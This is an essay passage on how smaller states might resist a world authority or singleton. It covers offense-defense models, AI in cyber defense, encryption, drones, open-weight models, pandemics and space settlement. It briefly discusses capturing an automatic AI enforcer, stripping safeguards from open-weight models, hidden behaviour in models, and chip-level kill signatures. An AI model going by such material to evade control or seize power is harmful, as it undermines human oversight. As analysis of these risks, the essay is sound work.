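States that agreed to build an automatic enforcer would have to decide who could change its instructions. If one state could, it would rule the others. If every state had to consent, any of them could block a change that the rest needed, such as a tighter limit on computing power. If nobody could, the enforcer would have to decide how old rules applied to new technology. The states would also have to build the enforcer in stages, and whichever side made the chips or wrote the software would have the best chance to seize it before it was strong enough to resist.

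## Which technologies help smaller powers hold out?

A state that refused to join a world authority would need some way to resist whoever tried to force it in. Nuclear weapons are the best protection available today, but only nine states have them. The others would have to rely on technologies that make a country much easier to defend than to conquer.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

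*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, by the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann, defines the offence-defence balance for wars over territory as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to win, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If a country spends $1 billion on defence and an invader needs to spend $3 billion to beat it, the balance is 3 to 1, and the country can hold out against a neighbour that spends twice as much as it does.

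This ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and found that, in both cases, growing investment helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

One invasion model can be set up with ten places where an army could cross the border. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each crossing, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so the defending troops are spread evenly. If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at every crossing. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two crossings, loses 0.4 of a unit in each battle, and gets 1.2 units into the country. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at every crossing,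 which is just enough to stop the one unit that can attack there.

At that point the attacker's total size no longer matters, because an army of 50 units could still send only one to each crossing. A small country would need only enough units to fill its own border. But the model covers only one battle, and a real attacker with 50 units could keep sending fresh troops until the defenders ran out.

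Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found the flaw and the defender has not, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
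|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for finding flaws therefore hurt the defender at first and help later. The more flaws there are, the more thorough the search must be before the defender benefits. With 1,000 flaws instead of 10, an attacker would almost certainly have a usable one if both sides found 99% of them, and both would have to find 99.99% to reduce the attacker's chance to about 10%. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. But two sides that use similar AI will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this helps the defender.

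Larger missile exchanges can favour the attacker because interceptors sometimes miss. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, and the defender fires one interceptor at each with an 80% chance of success, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, an average of 20 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a defender could ever deploy enough interceptors to reverse this. The effect could still help a small state that is firing at an invader's ship.

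### Has AI helped attackers or defenders of software?

From April 2026, Anthropic gave access to its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations including large American companies, which used it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these companies with Chinese ones, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. Relative to the Chinese companies, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Their own security teams published about 4 flaws a month per company before they had the model and about 32 afterwards. Vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

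Attackers did not seem to use the extra disclosures. Both before and after the launch, they exploited about 6.5 of these companies' newly disclosed flaws a month within three months of publication. The companies may have been getting to the flaws before attackers did, or attackers may never have been interested in the extra ones. Mosk could not yet tell which. He could rule out a doubling of attacks, but his numbers were too small to rule out a moderate rise.

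*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 newly published security flaws in public records for the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier. But the typical delay between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited stayed at 2 to 5 days, as in every year since 2022.

Repairing flaws has become harder than finding them. By November 2026 Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers of other organisations' software, and Lbath and colleagues found that the maintainers had fixed 5% of them. Several maintainers had already asked the company to slow down, according to Aspen Digital. A repair also helps only those who install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and many computers go without it for months. If both sides in the ten-flaw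 example had found 95% of the flaws but the defender had repaired only half of those it had found, the attacker's chance of having a usable one would be over 99% instead of 39%.

AI can also write software repairs. In tests on five programs, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found that some repairs passed the first checks but failed against later attacks. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests between AI agents, in which the defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attackers got in through 28.3%. But when the defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

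Attackers are improving too. In November 2026 Google said it had for the first time caught criminals using AI to find and exploit flaws with no human in charge, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected such attacks to grow because attackers can let AI act freely, while defenders have to worry about breaking their own systems, according to Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Martin also noted that there had not yet been a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. In a security company's tests, AI attackers fell for decoys such as fake passwords 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*.

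So far, AI seems to have helped defenders slightly more, at least when they are large software companies. Small states share some of the benefit, because every ministry that installs a Microsoft update gets the repairs in it. But many small states run old systems and have few specialists. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result assumes defenders will invest, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this worry from poorly funded organisations to whole countries.

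Small states would also depend on the leader's goodwill. The US National Security Agency reportedly knew of a serious flaw in Windows for about five years, and told Microsoft only in 2017, after losing control of the tool that exploited it. A country with much better AI than anyone else could repair its own systems and keep quiet about the flaws in everyone else's.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds almost no work for the defender. A common length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years to try half of them.

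A leader with a thousand times as much computing power would still need five billion years to break the encryption by brute force, and the defender could cancel this advantage by making the key ten bits longer. Hardly any other technology lets a poor country hold out against a rich one at so little expense.

Nobody has proved that the ciphers in use are hard to break, so a very capable AI might find a shortcut. A large quantum computer would also break the older methods that strangers use to agree on a key over the internet. The American standards agency published replacements in 2024, but an intelligence service could store today's messages and read them once it had such a machine.

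Attackers usually get around encryption instead of breaking it. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, reads messages on the phone, where they are decrypted for the owner. Encryption also tends to leave metadata exposed, meaning who contacted whom, when and from where. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." A government can also imprison people who refuse to hand over their keys, as British law allows, or shut down the network, as Iran did for about a week in November 2019.

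Bostrom expected cryptography to matter more as more of life and the economy moved online. Cryptography makes it harder for one authority to watch everybody, but it doesn't protect territory, since an army can occupy a town without reading anyone's messages. It could even help a ruler whose soldiers were machines. Digital signatures, which rely on similar mathematics, would let the machines verify his orders and ignore those from hackers or rebels.

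### Cheap drones

Ukraine is the best evidence that cheap weapons can help a weaker country. It had almost no navy left after Russia invaded in 2022, but it sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with two missiles and later sank several more ships with explosive drone boats. By the end of 2023 Russia had moved much of the fleet away from Crimea, and Ukraine was exporting grain by sea again.

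On land, Ukrainian units used small drones that cost about $500 each to make up for a shortage of artillery shells. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think-tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60–80% of the drones never reached their targets, and that most of the rest failed to destroy them. Even if only one drone in 20 destroyed a vehicle, Ukraine would spend about $10,000 on drones for each vehicle destroyed, while a modern tank costs several million dollars.

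Drones also make it hard to gather troops for an attack, because their operators can see and hit anything that moves within several kilometres of the front. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker breaks through by concentrating its forces where the defender is weak. If drones prevent this, they favour the defender. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, with enormous loss of life.

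But Russia also used drones, launching about 800 long-range drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities on one night in September 2025. Ukraine could not afford to shoot them all down with missiles that cost far more than the drones, so it started building interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. Garfinkel and Dafoe had suggested in 2019 that defence by drone might eventually overtake attack, because a drone, unlike a missile, can wait in the air and take on several attackers in turn. They called this plausible but far from certain, and the war has not settled the question.

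Drones have also helped a stronger country win. In 2020 Azerbaijan, which had several times Armenia's military budget, used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of the Armenian artillery and armour in Nagorno-Karabakh, and won the war in 44 days. The Armenian side had few drones and poor defences against them.

Ukraine is also unusual for a small power. It had about 40 million people before the invasion, and it received money, weapons and satellite intelligence from much richer countries. It bought many of its drone parts from China, which could stop selling them. Russia had far fewer factories than a country that had outgrown the rest of the world would have. $500 drones would help against such a country only if the defender could make enough to cover its territory and keep replacing the ones it lost.

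### Open-weight AI

A small state that cannot afford to train a leading AI model can download one that another developer has published. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can withdraw them. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on unmonitored private machines. AISI presents this as a danger, but it also means that a would-be world ruler could not take the model back.

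Open-weight models are capable enough to matter to smaller powers. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, came out four months after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies. In Anthropic's own comparison, which Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 built a complete attack on a piece of software in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

A small state with 1,000 AI chips could run only a thousandth as many copies of the same model as a leader with a million chips. This disadvantage matters less for software defence, because the leader gains little from its extra copies once the small state has used AI to find nearly all the flaws in its own software. Weapons research has no such end point, so there the leader's extra copies would keep widening the gap. A small state that rents its computing power from foreign data centres could also lose it suddenly.

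A state that ran its air defences on a Chinese or American open-weight model would risk hidden behaviour, even though it could inspect the parameters. It would also depend on the leading developers continuing to release models. Open-weight models set a minimum level of AI that every state can have, and that minimum stops rising if the releases stop. During an intelligence explosion, it might soon be of little use against the leader.

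### Biological weapons

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason to expect that biology favours attack. In most fields, the leading AI developers can use their better models to defend against people with weaker ones. But even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a worse one.

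Even a vaccine developed quickly can come too late to prevent many deaths. Scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, and the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine did so that December, which was extremely fast by historical standards. By then, well over a million people had died.

Small groups have struggled to use biological weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its repeated attempts to kill people with biological agents in the early 1990s failed. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Expert advice from AI might remove some of the obstacles, though a group would still need laboratory skills.

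Even a working biological weapon would be a poor way to defend a country. It acts too slowly to stop an invading army, and an infectious disease would spread to the defender's own people. A small state could threaten to release one in revenge, as nuclear powers threaten retaliation, but its enemies would have good reason to strike first. The state might also struggle to keep the weapon from its own extremists.

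The spread of the ability to start pandemics might mainly increase support for a world authority. Suppose 200 groups could each start a deadly pandemic, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one did so would be about 18% in one year and 86% over ten. Many people might then accept the worldwide policing that Bostrom described, although the authority running it would face enemies it could not easily find.

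### Building defences on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people should deliberately change the balance. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls his programme "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones. He most fears that badly designed superintelligent AI will either destroy humanity or permanently take power away from it.

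Buterin first set out the idea in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, using geography as an example. Switzerland's mountains helped it stay independent and decentralised, and the highlands of South-East Asia sheltered peoples who did not want to live under lowland kingdoms. He wants technology to give everybody this kind of protection. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he thinks defence, decentralisation and democracy go together because people have less need of a strong ruler to protect them when power is spread widely and attackers rarely gain anything.

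His examples include encryption, secure software, and filters or ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air. The lamps are the most interesting for biology because they would work against a new disease before anyone had developed a vaccine and would be of little use to an attacker.

Many tools help both attackers and defenders. Lbath and colleagues divide research on software flaws into four tasks and judge that three can serve both sides. A missile shield protects its owner, but it would also let the owner strike first with less fear of retaliation. Some tools do give one side an advantage. For example, some programming languages prevent a common kind of memory error altogether. Google's Android team adopted them for new code, which did nothing to help attackers, and memory errors fell from 76% of the system's flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025.

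Another objection is that competition decides what people build. Companies develop what they can sell, and armies want weapons at least as good as their rivals'. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, launched a programme for defensive startups inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, but its budget must be tiny compared with what the largest AI companies spend. Defensive tools have spread fastest where there was a commercial reason to want them. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but largely gave up because online shopping and banking needed it. Demand for clean air is weaker because a building's owner pays for the air-cleaning lamps and much of the benefit goes to other people.

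This objection is strong, but it does not defeat the proposal, because governments can pay for things that markets neglect, as they do with vaccines. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly argues that it is worth moving the balance towards defence, whichever side now has the advantage.

Not all of Buterin's proposals for AI rely on decentralisation. According to Coinlive, he also suggested legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial AI hardware. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from international bodies. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. This would guard against somebody capturing an automatic enforcer and using it against rivals. But whoever controlled the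 signatures could still threaten to stop the whole world's AI, and a state with its own chip factories could make chips that needed no signature.

### Distance in space

Distance would help protect a settlement far from Earth. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. No technology consistent with known physics can shorten these delays, so an authority on Earth would have to let a distant settlement run its own affairs day by day.

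Attacking a settlement would also be expensive. In 2020 NASA needed a rocket weighing over 500 tonnes at launch to land a one-tonne rover on Mars. Reusable rockets make this cheaper, but an invasion force would still spend months in transit, visible to anyone with a good telescope. The defenders would have air, fuel and factories nearby, while the invaders would have to bring everything with them.

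An early settlement could not use these advantages, because it would need medicines, spare parts and computer chips from Earth. Good opportunities to launch ships to Mars come only once every 26 months, and a government that controlled the launches could force a rebellious settlement to give in by cancelling the next one. The history of colonies suggests that dependence can outweigh distance. Ships from Britain usually took a month or two to reach its American colonies, which broke away in 1776, but the first convicts took about eight months to reach Australia, which stayed loyal.

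Some people are already thinking about independence for a settlement on Mars. SpaceX's terms of service for Starlink, its internet business, have described Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. The clause probably has little legal force, because the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its citizens do in space. Courts would have less power over a settlement that could feed and supply itself.

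Conquest would be far harder between stars. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to about three-quarters of humanity's annual energy use, and it would have to brake at the other end. The trip to the nearest star would take 42 years. If a settlement there rebelled, Earth would hear about it 4.2 years later, and a fleet that left at once would arrive about 47 years after the revolt. A settlement whose economy grew by 10% a year would by then be about 85 times richer. A fleet that carried self-replicating machines could build its army after it arrived, but the settlement would have had the same machines for much longer.

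Destroying a settlement on another planet would be easier than conquering it. A one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light would hit a planet with the energy of about 100 megatons of TNT, twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. An authority on Earth could therefore threaten to destroy a settlement that it could not govern. But the settlement could make the same threat against Earth, whose position anyone can calculate centuries ahead, and then neither could claim supremacy.

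A singleton that formed before people settled other stars would have a much easier task, because it could decide who left and what they took. It could send one of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's loyal AI governors with each ship, so the settlements would remain part of the singleton without needing orders from Earth. But it would have to control every launch, because a chasing ship of the same speed would never catch one that had left without permission.
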